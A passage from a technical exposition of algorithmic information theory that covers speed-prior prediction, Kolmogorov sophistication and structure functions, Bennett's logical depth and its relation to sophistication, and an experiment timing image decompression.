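The drawback is having to choose the limits. A predictor built for n² steps has no guarantee for a source that needs n³, and a code limit of 3 × log n doesn't reach 100 bits until there are about ten billion bits of data. S_Kt avoids this choice by covering every polynomial, but it takes too much computation to run. The choice resembles the one between K^t, which has a fixed time limit, and Kt. In practice, people who want to use a speed prior tend to add a limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms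 with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) replaces S_Fast with a version for programs of a fixed length, because running every program for every amount of time is impractical.

Vovk's predictor tries every piece of code, which is feasible only because the code is so short. In recent work, Goldberg and colleagues discuss a more demanding goal, a predictor whose running time is polynomial in the source program's length s as well as its time limit t. They start from the time-bounded universal distribution, which is the distribution of a universal machine's output when it runs random bits as a program for t steps. Sampling from it is easy, but prediction requires samples that agree with the data so far. The known method for this can take time exponential in s, because it slows down as the gap grows between the data's complexity with a time limit and its complexity without one.

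A 2026 result avoids this problem with a predictor that divides the data into large blocks. The predictor gives the programs all the earlier blocks without penalty and requires them to match only the part of the current block seen so far. The gap for the whole history is then spread over many blocks, so it is small in most of them. The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm can distinguish strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program at all. Under this assumption, prediction takes polynomial time but needs a great deal of data. Suppose that s is 1,000 and we want single-bit predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of positions. Solomonoff induction needs about a million bits, apart from constants, while the theorem's bound is about 10^14.

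The assumption is also probably false. A pseudorandom generator with a 300-bit program and a 500-bit seed is an 800-bit source, and a predictor that efficiently learned all such sources would break the generator. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), even the probabilities in the time-bounded universal distribution can be calculated efficiently, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions don't exist. S_Kt would learn the generator's output after about 800 errors plus a term that grows with log n, so the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find the seed rather than a shortage of data.

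## Sophistication: the length of the structured part

A million typical coin flips have about the highest Kolmogorov complexity a million-bit string can have, and a penalty on running time hardly changes that. But flipping a coin is a simple process. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans make the same point with television in *The problem of Sophistication*. White noise takes the most bits to describe and a repeating pattern takes hardly any, but nobody would watch either for long. The broadcasts people do watch, with faces, landscapes and plot twists, fall in between. So does noise with more black pixels than white, so medium complexity doesn't identify the interesting broadcasts either.

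Sophistication counts only the bits that describe structure. The sophistication of the data is the length of the smallest model used in any two-part description (a model plus a residual) that is nearly as short as possible. Coin flips have a sophistication close to zero because "any string of this length" is a good enough model for them.

Kolmogorov presented the idea at a conference in Tallinn in 1973 but published only a few lines about it. The information theorist Thomas Cover later recalled "taking many long hours trying to understand the motivation". Koppel developed a version for infinite sequences in the 1980s and named the measure sophistication.

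### Models that halt on every input

Antunes and Fortnow (2003), in *Sophistication Revisited*, simplified Koppel's definition for finite strings. Their models are programs that take an input and halt whatever the input is. The sophistication of x at significance level c, written soph_c(x), is the length of the shortest program p such that

- p halts on every input,
- p prints x when given some input d, and
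- length of p + length of d ≤ K(x) + c.

If no program for the 1,000 flips with 100 heads is shorter than their 474-bit two-part description (leaving out fixed program text), and c is 10, then a model qualifies when its total is at most 484 bits. The 10-bit model that states the number of heads qualifies, with a total of 474. So do the 18-bit model that states the number in each half, with a total of 479, and a 474-bit model that contains the shortest program for the whole sequence, ignores its input and leaves no residual. The rougher model "between 96 and 103 heads" has only 7 bits and also qualifies, with a total of about 481, so the sophistication is at most 7 bits. The model "any 1,000 bits" is smaller still, but it doesn't qualify because its total is 526 bits longer than the shortest description.

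In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information they contain about their source. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, gives the example of the number of heads in a sequence of coin flips. Once we know this number, all sequences with that many heads are equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. The paper uses the same term for any model that is part of a description of the data as short as the shortest program that outputs them. The smallest such model is called the minimal sufficient statistic.

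Models must halt on every input, which excludes the universal machine because it runs forever on some inputs. Without this requirement, the universal machine would be a model of every string. Suppose an interpreter for it takes 300 bits. Given the shortest program for x as input, the interpreter prints x, and the total length is K(x) + 300. With c at 300 or more, no string could have a sophistication above 300, because everything specific to the string would count as residual.

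Kolmogorov's own models were finite sets of strings. A set S is a model of x if it contains x. The length of the model is K(S), the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts, and the residual takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. We can convert a set S into a program that lists S and prints the member whose number it receives. We can convert a program p into a set by running it on every input of the same length as d and collecting the outputs, which gives at most 2^(length of d) strings. This works only because p halts on all those inputs. Otherwise we could never complete the list. Stating the length of d adds a logarithmic number of bits.

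The two versions therefore agree up to logarithmic terms if c may also change by a logarithmic amount. Antunes and colleagues report the same for versions that use computable probability distributions, including the "effective complexity" that Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed from a physics perspective. The agreement also holds for a variant that requires only that x be a typical member of S.

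### The structure function

Kolmogorov's structure function shows what happens when we limit the length of the model. For each limit α, it gives the number of residual bits left by the best model within the limit:

h_x(α) = the smallest log |S| over sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For a string x of n bits, the curve starts at about n, where the limit α allows only the set of all n-bit strings as a model. It reaches zero at about α = K(x), where the limit allows a set that contains only x. In between, it can't fall below the line K(x) − α, because the model and the residual would then together describe x in fewer than K(x) bits. It also falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the limit, because we can always cut a set in half and use one more bit to specify which half contains x.

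These rules still allow very different curves. The table gives them for three strings of 1,000 bits, ignoring logarithmic terms and fixed program text:

| Limit on model length | Typical coin flips, K = 1,000 | Flips with 100 heads, K = 474 | String that no small model fits, K = 474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 990 | 464 | 990 |
| 100 | 900 | 374 | 900 |
| 300 | 700 | 174 | 700 |
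| 474 | 526 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the coin flips, the curve is a straight diagonal that lies on the line K(x) − α from the start. Each additional bit of model removes only one bit of residual, so the string has no structure for a model to capture. For the string with 100 heads, the curve drops steeply over the first 10 bits, meets its line there, and follows it down to zero. For the third string, the curve looks the same as the one for coin flips until the limit reaches 474 bits, where it falls from 526 to zero. The sophistication is the limit at which the curve first comes within c bits of the line. With c close to zero, the sophistication of the three strings is about 0, 10 and 474 bits.

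The theory doesn't really distinguish the first two, because its results hold only up to terms of about log n, which is 10 bits here, and a string counts as stochastic if its sophistication is no larger than that. Gács and colleagues warn that for very regular data, such terms can outweigh everything else.

A small set that contains x may not explain it well, since x might be a very unusual member. The shortfall, log |S| minus the complexity of x given S, measures how unusual x is. If the model is "any 1,000 bits", the sequence with 100 heads has a shortfall of 526 bits, and fewer than about one in 2^526 members of the set are that easy to describe. If the model states the number of heads, the shortfall is about zero. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection*, prove that, for every limit on model length, x is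 as typical of the smallest set containing it as of any other set within the limit, up to logarithmic terms. The same holds for the set with the shortest two-part description, so minimum description length finds a best-fitting model for every string, not just with high probability.

The theorem is also useful in practice because a machine can search for smaller and smaller sets that contain x, and its best result never gets worse, whereas no such procedure exists for the shortfall itself. Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest an application to lossy compression. To send a picture of rain over a slow channel, one can send the information that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver choose the drops at random. This works to the extent that the real picture is a typical picture of rain.

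### Strings that no small model fits

Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that some structure functions stay far above the line "till the very end", in Kolmogorov's words as Péter Gács remembers them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi sharpened this result by showing that every curve that obeys the rules above is the structure function of some string, up to logarithmic terms. Strings of nearly maximal sophistication are the extreme case, and a counting argument shows that they exist.

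For each length α from 0 to 700, consider the sets of at most 2^(989−α) strings that α-bit programs can list. There are at most 2^α programs of that length, so these sets cover at most 2^989 strings. The sets for all 701 lengths together cover fewer than 2^999 strings, which is half the number of 1,000-bit strings. Let x be the first 1,000-bit string in numerical order that is in none of these sets. Any model of x with α ≤ 700 bits then has more than 2^(989−α) members, so the two-part description is longer than 989 bits.

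But x has a much shorter program. The number of halting programs of at most 700 bits takes 701 bits to write down. As with a halting string, a machine can use this number to find everything that those programs print. It then has all the sets and can search for the first string that they miss. If the fixed instructions take 100 bits, K(x) is at most 801. Every model of up to 700 bits therefore gives a description more than 188 bits longer than K(x). For any c up to 188, the sophistication of x is above 700, so nearly all of its information counts as structure. For longer strings, the same argument puts the sophistication within a logarithmic amount of the full length.

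The argument defines x but doesn't let anyone write it out, because no program computes the number of halting programs. Nor can anyone prove that a particular long, written-out string has high sophistication. The set that contains only x takes barely more bits to describe than x does, so sophistication can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant. Proving that a string has a sophistication of a million bits would therefore also prove that its complexity is at least nearly a million bits, and every sound formal system has a limit above which it can't prove such statements. Finzi and colleagues cite Chaitin for the estimate that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

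Kolmogorov called such strings absolutely non-stochastic and questioned whether they occur in nature. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* (2006) explains Kolmogorov's distinction between two senses of randomness. Coin flips are random in a positive sense, because a simple random process typically produces them. A non-stochastic string is random only in the negative sense that it has no short description, and it could be a typical outcome only of a process about as complex as the string itself. The complexity of x is at least 199 bits below its length, and fair coin flips would produce such a string less than once in 2^199 attempts.

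### The choice of significance level

The definition does not fix c, and for some strings a small change in c greatly changes the sophistication. Suppose that a string of a million bits has a complexity of 999,000 and that no small model fits it better than "any million bits", which gives a description 1,000 bits longer than the shortest. If c is 900, that description is too long, and the sophistication is about 999,000. If c is 1,100, the model qualifies, and the sophistication is close to zero.

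Antunes and colleagues prove that much smaller changes in c can be enough. For some constant e and every large enough c, there are infinitely many strings x for which

soph_c(x) − soph_(c + e log c)(x) ≥ ¾ × length of x.

If e were 5, for example, raising c from 1,024 to 1,074 would lower the sophistication of some arbitrarily long strings by three quarters of their length. A somewhat larger increase in c can bring that fraction as close to one as we like.

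Some strings are less sensitive to c. For the 1,000 flips with 100 heads, the sophistication is only about 10 bits even when c is close to zero, so a larger c can lower it by no more than that. The 3-bit model "at most 125 heads" qualifies once c reaches about 70. But since we can't compute the structure function, we usually can't tell which kind of string we have. Antunes and colleagues conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of c instead of a single number. This amounts to keeping Kolmogorov's whole curve and resolves the objection, but we can no longer simply say that one string has more structure than another.

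Antunes and Fortnow's coarse sophistication keeps a single number by making the excess part of the score:

coarse sophistication of x = the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c over all c.

The million-bit string above now scores about 1,000, because accepting an excess of 1,000 bits reduces the model to almost nothing. The score no longer jumps, and there is no c to choose. However, the score of an n-bit string x can't exceed about half its length, because the model that contains only x scores about K(x), the model "any n bits" scores about n − K(x), and the smaller of these is at most n/2. The definition also gives one bit of excess the same weight as one bit of model, and nothing seems to require equal weights.

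*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) attributes part of the trouble to the bits that mark where the model ends. A two-part description has to specify the length of each part, whereas a single program has to specify only its total length. The number of extra bits varies with the length of the model, since some numbers, such as 2^20, take fewer bits to write down than others of similar size. The curve can therefore dip a little at a larger model merely because its length takes few bits to write down. The paper argues that a version without c would have to allow for these extra bits.

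### Two problems that may be fatal

In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), Bloem and colleagues argue that a measure of structure needs a guarantee like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, and that it should be unbounded and should not equal K(x) up to a constant. They find that almost all published versions fail at least one of these tests and that the others don't measure what people mean by structure.

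Several definitions of sophistication measure a model's length by the length of the index that a universal machine gives it, but these indices can be much longer than necessary. In a talk, Bloem and colleagues describe a machine that runs model number i only when its program starts with 2^i zeros followed by a one. Kolmogorov complexity barely changes on this machine, because a program can start with a fixed prefix that selects an efficient universal machine to run the rest. The prefix does not shorten the models' indices, though, and a model that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe offers. Bloem and colleagues also prove that for two suitably chosen machines, every string's two sophistications differ by at least half of the smaller one.

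This problem can be fixed by replacing the length of the index with the length of the shortest program that computes an index for the model or for an equivalent one. Kolmogorov's K(S) already does this. Antunes and colleagues' version also avoids the problem, because it requires a machine that can express any other machine's models by adding a fixed number of bits to each.

This repair doesn't solve the other problem, the balance between underfitting and overfitting. Model lengths are now fixed up to a constant, but c, which decides whether a description is short enough, is also a constant. For example, we could choose a machine that adds 1,000 bits to every model outside some favoured family. If c is below 1,000, this can exclude all the other models, so that the favoured family determines the sophistication.

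If the definition allows a universal model and we favour it, the sophistication of every string is below a fixed bound, and all structure is treated as noise. If we instead favour models that contain a single string, noise counts as structure too, and the sophistication of every string equals its Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. A million coin flips would then have a sophistication of about a million. Kolmogorov's finite sets don't include a universal model, but they include sets with a single member, so his version can overfit.

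Requiring models to halt on every input excludes the universal machine, but not a copy of it with a time limit. Bloem and colleagues let the copy run a program of m bits for A(m) steps, where A is the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Any program that anyone could run to completion therefore finishes well within the limit. The copy has a fixed length and always halts. If a string has a near-shortest program that finishes in time, the copy describes the string as briefly as the universal machine does, up to a constant.

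So on some machines, all such strings have a sophistication below a fixed bound. The same is true on any machine once c exceeds the length of the copy. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a string produced by a probabilistic machine whose transition rules encode the collected works of Shakespeare, all of which would count as noise.

For programs that halt on every input, coarse sophistication is also provably bounded on all these strings, whichever machine one uses. With finite sets, one can take the set of all strings that some k-bit program prints within the time limit. Specifying this set takes only the number k and a fixed program. The coarse sophistication of a text whose complexity is ten million bits is therefore below 100 bits plus a constant.

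Bloem and colleagues conclude that many divisions between structure and noise may be equally reasonable, and that "there is no such thing as sophistication". They call their general arguments informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Gács and colleagues had also seen that the division can depend on one's interests. In a painting, for example, the relevant part might be the image, the brush strokes or something finer. But they expected a mathematical condition to force a sensible choice.

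The objection can be partly answered. If switching machines changes every length by at most 1,000 bits, the structure function shifts by at most about 1,000 bits in either direction, which hardly alters its shape for strings with millions of bits. The problem arises from reading a single number off the curve with a c smaller than the constants that separate machines. If c grows with the logarithm of the string's length, it exceeds those constants for long enough strings.

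The objection based on the time-limited copy is harder to answer. Antunes and colleagues proved a theorem that supports it, since the theorem implies that only strings with extreme running times can have high sophistication. Finzi and colleagues give a physical example. Two fluids produce elaborate patterns as they mix, but with unlimited computation, a short simulation started from random initial data could reproduce them, so their sophistication is low. For the data people encounter, the objection seems right, and sophistication without a time limit doesn't measure what one would ordinarily call structure.

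*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), which studies how cream mixes into coffee, maintains that sophistication distinguishes interesting from random information more cleanly than any other measure. It also explains why sophistication is harder to approximate than K. Approximating K only requires compressing the data, but for sophistication one has to search for both a model and a short description of the data given that model, and the two searches depend on each other.

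Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, still take the smallest model in the best two-part description as the structure of an object. They ask how many bits it takes to describe the model of a whole, given the models of its parts. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each of two programs. Turning it into a reusable function shortens the two programs together but neither one alone, so the combination has structure that the parts lack. Elmoznino and colleagues ignore constant and logarithmic terms, assuming that the differences between models are too large for such terms to matter. That assumption leaves out the machines that Bloem and colleagues constructed. Their own experiments use approximations that a computer can handle, so what counts as structure there also depends on those approximations.

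### Models that record which programs halt

Even when a string x has large sophistication, its smallest model may have little to do with the pattern in x. Let k be the complexity of x. A machine can run all programs of up to k bits in parallel and list each new string they print. Let N be the number of strings it eventually lists. In real cases N has about k binary digits, but as a small example, suppose that N is 53 (110101 in binary) and that x is at position 50 (110010), counting from zero.

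Both numbers begin with 110, and then N continues with 1 and the position of x with 0. The digits 110 are enough to define a model. We run the listing until 52 strings (110100 in binary) have appeared, which must happen because N is larger, and take the four strings whose positions begin with 1100, namely 48 to 51. The model takes three bits and picking x out of the four strings takes two, for a total of five, one fewer than the six digits of the position. In general, the two parts together take about k bits, apart from the few needed to state k, so the model is a sufficient statistic for x.

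Yet the digits of N record only how many strings have short programs, and contain nothing specific to x. Unrelated strings that appear at similar points in the listing have the same model. Gács and colleagues introduced such universal models and showed that the leading digits of a similar number, the count of halting programs, always yield a sufficient model of nearly the smallest possible size. Antunes and colleagues report the complaint that in some cases such a model can hardly count as the data with the noise removed.

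Nikolai Vereshchagin addressed this by admitting only strong models, those that a short program can compute from the data while halting on every possible input. A program can find the universal model from x by waiting for x to appear in the listing, but it never halts if it is given a string that doesn't appear. The set of all sequences with the same number of heads as x is a strong model, because a program that counts the heads and outputs that set halts on every string.

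A program of this kind assigns a model to every string, not just to x. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, credits Milovanov with observing that a strong model is therefore essentially one of the classes produced by a simple rule for sorting all strings. The description then consists of the sorting rule, the class that contains x, and the position of x in that class. For the 1,000 flips, the rule "sort by number of heads" takes a small, fixed number of bits, the class takes 10 bits, and the position takes 464.

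Strong models also have drawbacks. Some strings, which Vereshchagin called strange, have no strong model among their minimal sufficient statistics. For others, the smallest sufficient strong model is much larger than the smallest sufficient model of any kind, and Antunes and colleagues note that such strings can occur with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments. Still, every shape of structure function occurs among strings for which strong models do as well as any others. Bloem and colleagues object that, given x, a program can easily compute the set containing only x, so such sets are strong models too. A machine that favours these sets would still make sophistication equal to K(x).

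Banerjee asks which sorting rules come from symmetry, meaning that two strings belong to the same class if some transformation from a given group turns one into the other. For example, the group of all possible reorderings of the bits sorts strings by their number of 1s. If any rearrangement of the set of n-bit strings is allowed as a transformation, every sorting rule comes from a symmetry, so requiring symmetry changes nothing. Banerjee therefore concentrates on reversible linear transformations, in which each new bit records whether the number of 1s among certain old bits is odd or even. Only 100 of the 4,140 ways to sort the eight three-bit strings into classes come from symmetries of this kind.

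With only these classes as models, the structure function lies between K(x) − α and n − α, and both extremes occur. Some strings have a sophistication near zero under Kolmogorov's definition but near K(x) when the models must come from linear symmetry. These strings have a simple pattern that linear symmetry can't express. Banerjee proves more generally that any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. A search that finds no good symmetric model therefore shows that the string has little symmetric structure, but the string need not be random.

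## Logical depth and its relation to sophistication

Sophistication measures structure by the length of a model. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring it by computing time instead. In the abstract of his 1988 paper, which Bédard reproduces, he contrasts trivial objects such as a gas or a perfect crystal with objects such as the human body, which contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". Bennett explains why running time captures this history in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

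### The fastest near-shortest program

The running time of the shortest program alone would be an unstable measure, because a program a few bits longer might finish far sooner. The logical depth of x at significance level c is therefore

depth_c(x) = the least running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + c bits.

For the million-bit string made of one repeated block, whose three programs are 700, 10,300 and 1,000,100 bits long, depth is a trillion steps if c is zero, five million once c reaches 9,600, and two million once c reaches 999,400. Unlike Levin's measure, depth needs no fixed exchange rate between length and time, which Bennett counts as an advantage. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a variant for problem solving, which measures the least work that leads to a successful response when the input may exceed the shortest sufficient one by a margin.

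Bennett's original definition instead takes the least running time among programs for x that are themselves incompressible to within c bits, whatever their length. He regards a program that can be compressed by s bits as an explanation with s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Any program within c bits of the shortest qualifies, up to a constant, because if it could be compressed by much more than c bits, the result would give a program for x shorter than the shortest. A longer program can also qualify, for example one that contains 1,000 random bits it never uses. Bennett's depth can therefore be smaller than the simpler version, but Antunes and colleagues report that the simpler version is at most some computable function of Bennett's, if c may change by a constant.

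His definition makes it easy to prove what he calls the slow growth law, that no fast deterministic process turns a shallow string into a deep one. Suppose an incompressible program prints x quickly, and a short program r quickly turns x into y. Running one after the other prints y quickly, and the combined program is compressible by at most about the length of r, so y is also shallow. With the simpler definition this step would fail, because the combined program might be far longer than the shortest program for y. A process that uses random bits can turn a shallow string into a deep one, but only with low probability.

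Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics allows the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but the slow growth law makes this unlikely in a short time. Adding a single bacterium removes this restriction, because copying a deep object adds little depth.

### Why zeros and coin flips are shallow and the halting string is deep

A loop that prints a million zeros takes perhaps 100 bits and little more than a million steps. When c is at least 100, the loop is at most c bits longer than the shortest program, however short that is, so the string is shallow.

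Coin flips are shallow for a different reason. A million typical flips have no program shorter than 999,980 bits, and a program that contains the flips verbatim is about 1,000,100 bits long. That program is within about 120 bits of the shortest, and it runs quickly because it only copies the data. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) prove the general case in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*.

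The digits of pi fall between shallow and deep. Bennett lists them among the nontrivial objects, while Antunes and colleagues count every efficiently computable string as non-deep. Both classifications are reasonable, because computing the digits takes longer than copying them but not astronomically longer.

The halting string for programs of up to 1,000 bits has about 2^1001 digits. A program of about 1,100 bits can print it, because that is long enough to include the number of those programs that halt. But this program has to run until the slowest of them has halted. Could another program of similar length print the string quickly?

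Suppose that a program of at most 1,200 bits prints the halting string within T steps, and that some 500-bit program runs for at least T steps before it halts. Running the 500-bit program gives a time limit, and running all programs of up to 1,200 bits for that long gives fewer than 2^1201 candidates for the halting string. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text, so we can write one that produces all the candidates, checks its own entry in each, and does the opposite of what most of the entries indicate. At least half the candidates are then wrong. A second program discards those and does the same with the rest, and after 1,201 rounds no candidate is left. Each of these programs needs 500 bits for the time limit, 11 for the number of the round and some fixed text, so it has fewer than 1,000 bits and the real halting string has a correct entry for it. The real string would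 therefore never be discarded, so it wasn't among the candidates, and any program of up to 1,200 bits that prints it must run longer than every halting program of 500 bits.

The number of halting programs is shallow, even though it contains all the information in the halting string. It has only 1,001 digits and is nearly incompressible, so the fastest good program contains a copy of the number and prints it. Bennett makes the same point about Chaitin's omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is chosen by coin flips. Such numbers can be the input to an enormous computation, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried it out.

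### Turning time into bits

Sophistication is measured in bits and depth in steps, so comparing them requires a conversion. The conversion uses the Busy Beaver function BB(k), which is the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. The depth of x in bits, written D_c(x), is the length of the shortest halting program that runs for at least depth_c(x) steps. The halting string above has a depth of more than 500 bits.

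The busy beaver function was first defined by the number of states in a Turing machine instead of program length. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) gives 107 steps as the maximum for four states and two symbols. For five states, it mentions a candidate of 47,176,870 steps, which a computer-checked proof confirmed in 2024. The function eventually grows faster than any computable function. Squaring a running time adds only a constant number of bits on this scale, and *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* extends this result to every computable function of the running time, including 2 raised to its power. The difference between Bennett's definition and the simpler one is therefore also at most a constant.

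Deep strings are improbable under the universal prior. The same paper shows that the programs that halt only after about BB(k) steps have a combined weight of roughly 2^(−k), which is the most they can contribute to the halting probability. Without the conversion from running time to k, the weighted average running time would be infinite, because for every string some programs wait longer than 2^(length) steps before printing it.

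### The theorem

Antunes and colleagues prove that D_c(x) and soph_c(x), the sophistication of x, are nearly the same function of c. For some constant e and every long enough string x of n bits,

D_(c + e log n)(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log n

soph_(c + e log n)(x) ≤ D_c(x) + e log n.

If e were 5, the extra terms for a million-bit string would be about 100 bits. A string with a sophistication of 10,000 bits at c = 50 would then have a program that finishes within BB(10,100) steps and is at most 150 bits longer than the string's shortest program.

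The proof of the first inequality uses a model to compute a time limit. Suppose a model p prints x when given the residual d, and p and d together are nearly as short as possible. Since p halts on every input, we can run it on all inputs of the same length as d and record the longest running time. This requires only p and the length of d, so a program barely longer than p can do it, and that program runs at least as long as the recorded time. The program that combines p and d is near-shortest and takes no longer than this maximum, so the depth of x in bits is at most about the length of p.

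The second inequality holds because we can build a model of x from a time limit. Suppose a near-shortest program of 1,000 bits prints x within BB(300) steps. We run all 1,000-bit programs in parallel and list their outputs in the order they finish. At the same time, we run all 300-bit programs and add a marker to the list whenever one halts. The slowest one that halts runs for about BB(300) steps, so x appears before the last marker. Our model is the finite set of strings between the two markers around x. There are at most 2^300 markers, so about 300 bits specify the set.

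The residual is the position of x in the set. If the set has 2^700 members, the position takes 700 bits and the total is 1,000, as it should be. A larger set needs a longer position but allows a shorter model, because the whole list has at most 2^1000 entries. For example, at most 2^200 sets can have 2^800 members, so we can number only the sets of that size and use 200 bits for the model. The two parts together therefore never take much more than 1,000 bits, and the sophistication is at most about 300.

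The agreement extends to whole curves. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, describe the time-bounded complexity K^t(x), with t measured by Busy Beaver values, as another way to get the curve that relates models to their residuals. Herrmann and Schmidhuber state that, up to logarithmic terms, a model of i bits with a residual of j bits corresponds to a program of i + j bits that runs for at most BB(i) steps.

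Depth is therefore unstable in the same way as sophistication. The earlier 1,000-bit string of complexity 474, which no small model fits, has a depth of around BB(474) steps as long as c is well below 526. Once c is large enough to admit the program that quotes the string, the depth drops to about 1,000 steps.

Because of its logarithmic terms, the theorem also gives no useful information about the full halting string. The logarithm of that string's length is about as large as its complexity, so the direct argument above is needed instead.

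### Why constants are not enough

Antunes and colleagues prove that e log n cannot be replaced with a constant, because the position of the border between a model and its residual can carry information. For example, the last nine bits of x can be read as a number i between 0 and 511. If the model contains the first i bits of x and the residual contains the rest except the last nine, the model can recover those nine by counting the bits of x it contains. With a larger model, this method saves more bits, eventually more than its instructions require.

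Some strings can be compressed by only a few bits, and only by a program that runs for a Busy Beaver time, so they are extremely deep at a small c. But the same few bits can be saved with a small, fast model, so their sophistication is low. For every large enough constant c, infinitely many strings have a depth in bits close to their full length, although their sophistication, even at a significance level of zero, stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the length.

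The trick does not work with prefix-free programs, because each part must mark its own end. The gap then runs in the opposite direction. For any fixed c, infinitely many strings have a sophistication that exceeds their depth in bits by at least a fixed fraction of their length.

### Infinite sequences and effective complexity

An exact version had existed for infinite sequences since the 1980s. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel interprets sophistication as the planning that went into a sequence and depth as its "evolvedness", and proves that the two are equal up to a constant after a suitable conversion. His depth differs slightly from depth for finite strings. Antunes and colleagues explain that it is the complexity of a function that bounds the running time along the whole sequence, whereas for a finite string the bound is a single number.

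Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity leads to a similar result. Their models are probability distributions. A good model must make x typical, and the model's complexity plus its entropy must be close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest good model. Ay and colleagues prove that if the effective complexity of x exceeds a small threshold, and x satisfies a technical condition, then the depth of x is greater than f(K(x)), where f can be any computable function. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the number K(x), plus constants and the length of a program for f. A tower of m exponents has a very short program, so we could choose it as f(m), and x would then have to be extraordinarily deep.

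Their proof uses the set of all strings that programs of about K(x) bits print within the time set by f. The uniform distribution on this set is simple, and it is a good model of x if x is in the set. So if x has high effective complexity, x isn't in the set. Below the threshold, a string can be as shallow as a sequence of coin flips, and Ay and colleagues compare the sudden change to a phase transition. Antunes and colleagues point out that their own theorem also gives the converse, so effective complexity agrees with depth in bits up to logarithmic terms.

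### What happens at feasible times

A program that counts to 2^118, about as many steps as a fast computer could have made since the Big Bang, needs only a short loop and the number 118. Every running time anyone will ever observe therefore corresponds to perhaps 100 bits of depth. The theorem's error terms are larger than this for strings of ordinary size, so the theorem, though true, tells us almost nothing about them.

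Depth measured in steps still distinguishes these strings. At c = 0, the million-bit string made of a repeated block is about a million times as deep as a million zeros. Both have sophistication close to zero, because a universal machine with a generous time limit can serve as the model of either. Such differences disappear in the proof because it uses computing time freely. For a residual of 464 bits, the first half of the proof runs the model 2^464 times, which is negligible on the Busy Beaver scale.

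It is possible in principle to prove that a string is deep, but Bennett notes that this takes exponential effort, because one has to find every program that prints the string in fewer than d steps and show that each is compressible. In general, nobody can prove that a string is shallow, because that requires a proof that some fast program is incompressible. Even a proof of depth gives only a number of steps, and converting that into a large number of bits would require knowing that no short program runs that long before halting.

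Bennett points out that nobody can exhibit a physical system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Doing so would require settling whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time. He argues, however, that some physical processes produce deep objects efficiently if cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist.

### Extra information separates the two measures

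Two shallow strings can be deep relative to each other. Bennett takes a random string and a deep one, and forms a third string with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere. The third string looks random and is shallow on its own. But if the machine is given the random string as input, producing the third takes as much work as producing the deep one.

*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* shows that such free information can also break the agreement between depth and sophistication. Its example is a string whose structure function stays as high as possible until the very end. Alexey Milovanov proved that if such a string has 1,000 bits and a complexity of 800, any 800 of its bits, together with a logarithmic number of extra bits, are enough to reconstruct the rest.

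We can split this string into halves x and y of 500 bits each. Each half alone is incompressible and shallow. Given x, a 300-bit program can produce y. The sophistication of y given x is also about 300 bits, but the depth of y given x is about 800 bits. If a 300-bit program could produce y from x much sooner than BB(800), then quoting x and running that program would print the whole string sooner than the string's depth allows.

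In the theorem for single strings, a model of 300 bits can't run much longer than BB(300). Here the model also has access to x, which contains information about which programs halt, so it can run far longer. The two measures agree again if we measure time by the Busy Beaver function for programs that also receive x. Otherwise, the difference between them depends on how much halting information x contains and how many more bits it takes to use it.

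The complexity of a pair (x, y) is the complexity of x plus that of y given x, whereas its depth in bits is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x. The depth rule holds up to a constant for strings whose K^t curves end with a large enough drop. A pair is therefore deep whenever either member is, and it can be deep even when neither is.

### Estimating depth from decompression times

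The time it takes to decompress a file is a rough stand-in for the depth of the data, because the compressed file is a short description of that data. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010), in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, timed the decompression of 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 × 600 pixels, including faces, microprocessors, handwriting, fractals, plain surfaces and computer-generated noise. They first compressed the pictures in the PNG format and shrank the files further with two optimizing programs. To reduce interference from other processes, they cleared the computer's cache between measurements and averaged at least 30 runs, each with the pictures in a different random order.

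The pictures fell into eight groups whose decompression times differed by more than the measurement error. Pictures of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took the longest to decompress, while random-looking pictures were among the fastest, close to the plain ones. The random-looking pictures had ranked near the top by file size. The largest file was 159.8 times the size of the smallest, but the longest decompression took only 2.46 times as long as the shortest. Zenil and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and time.

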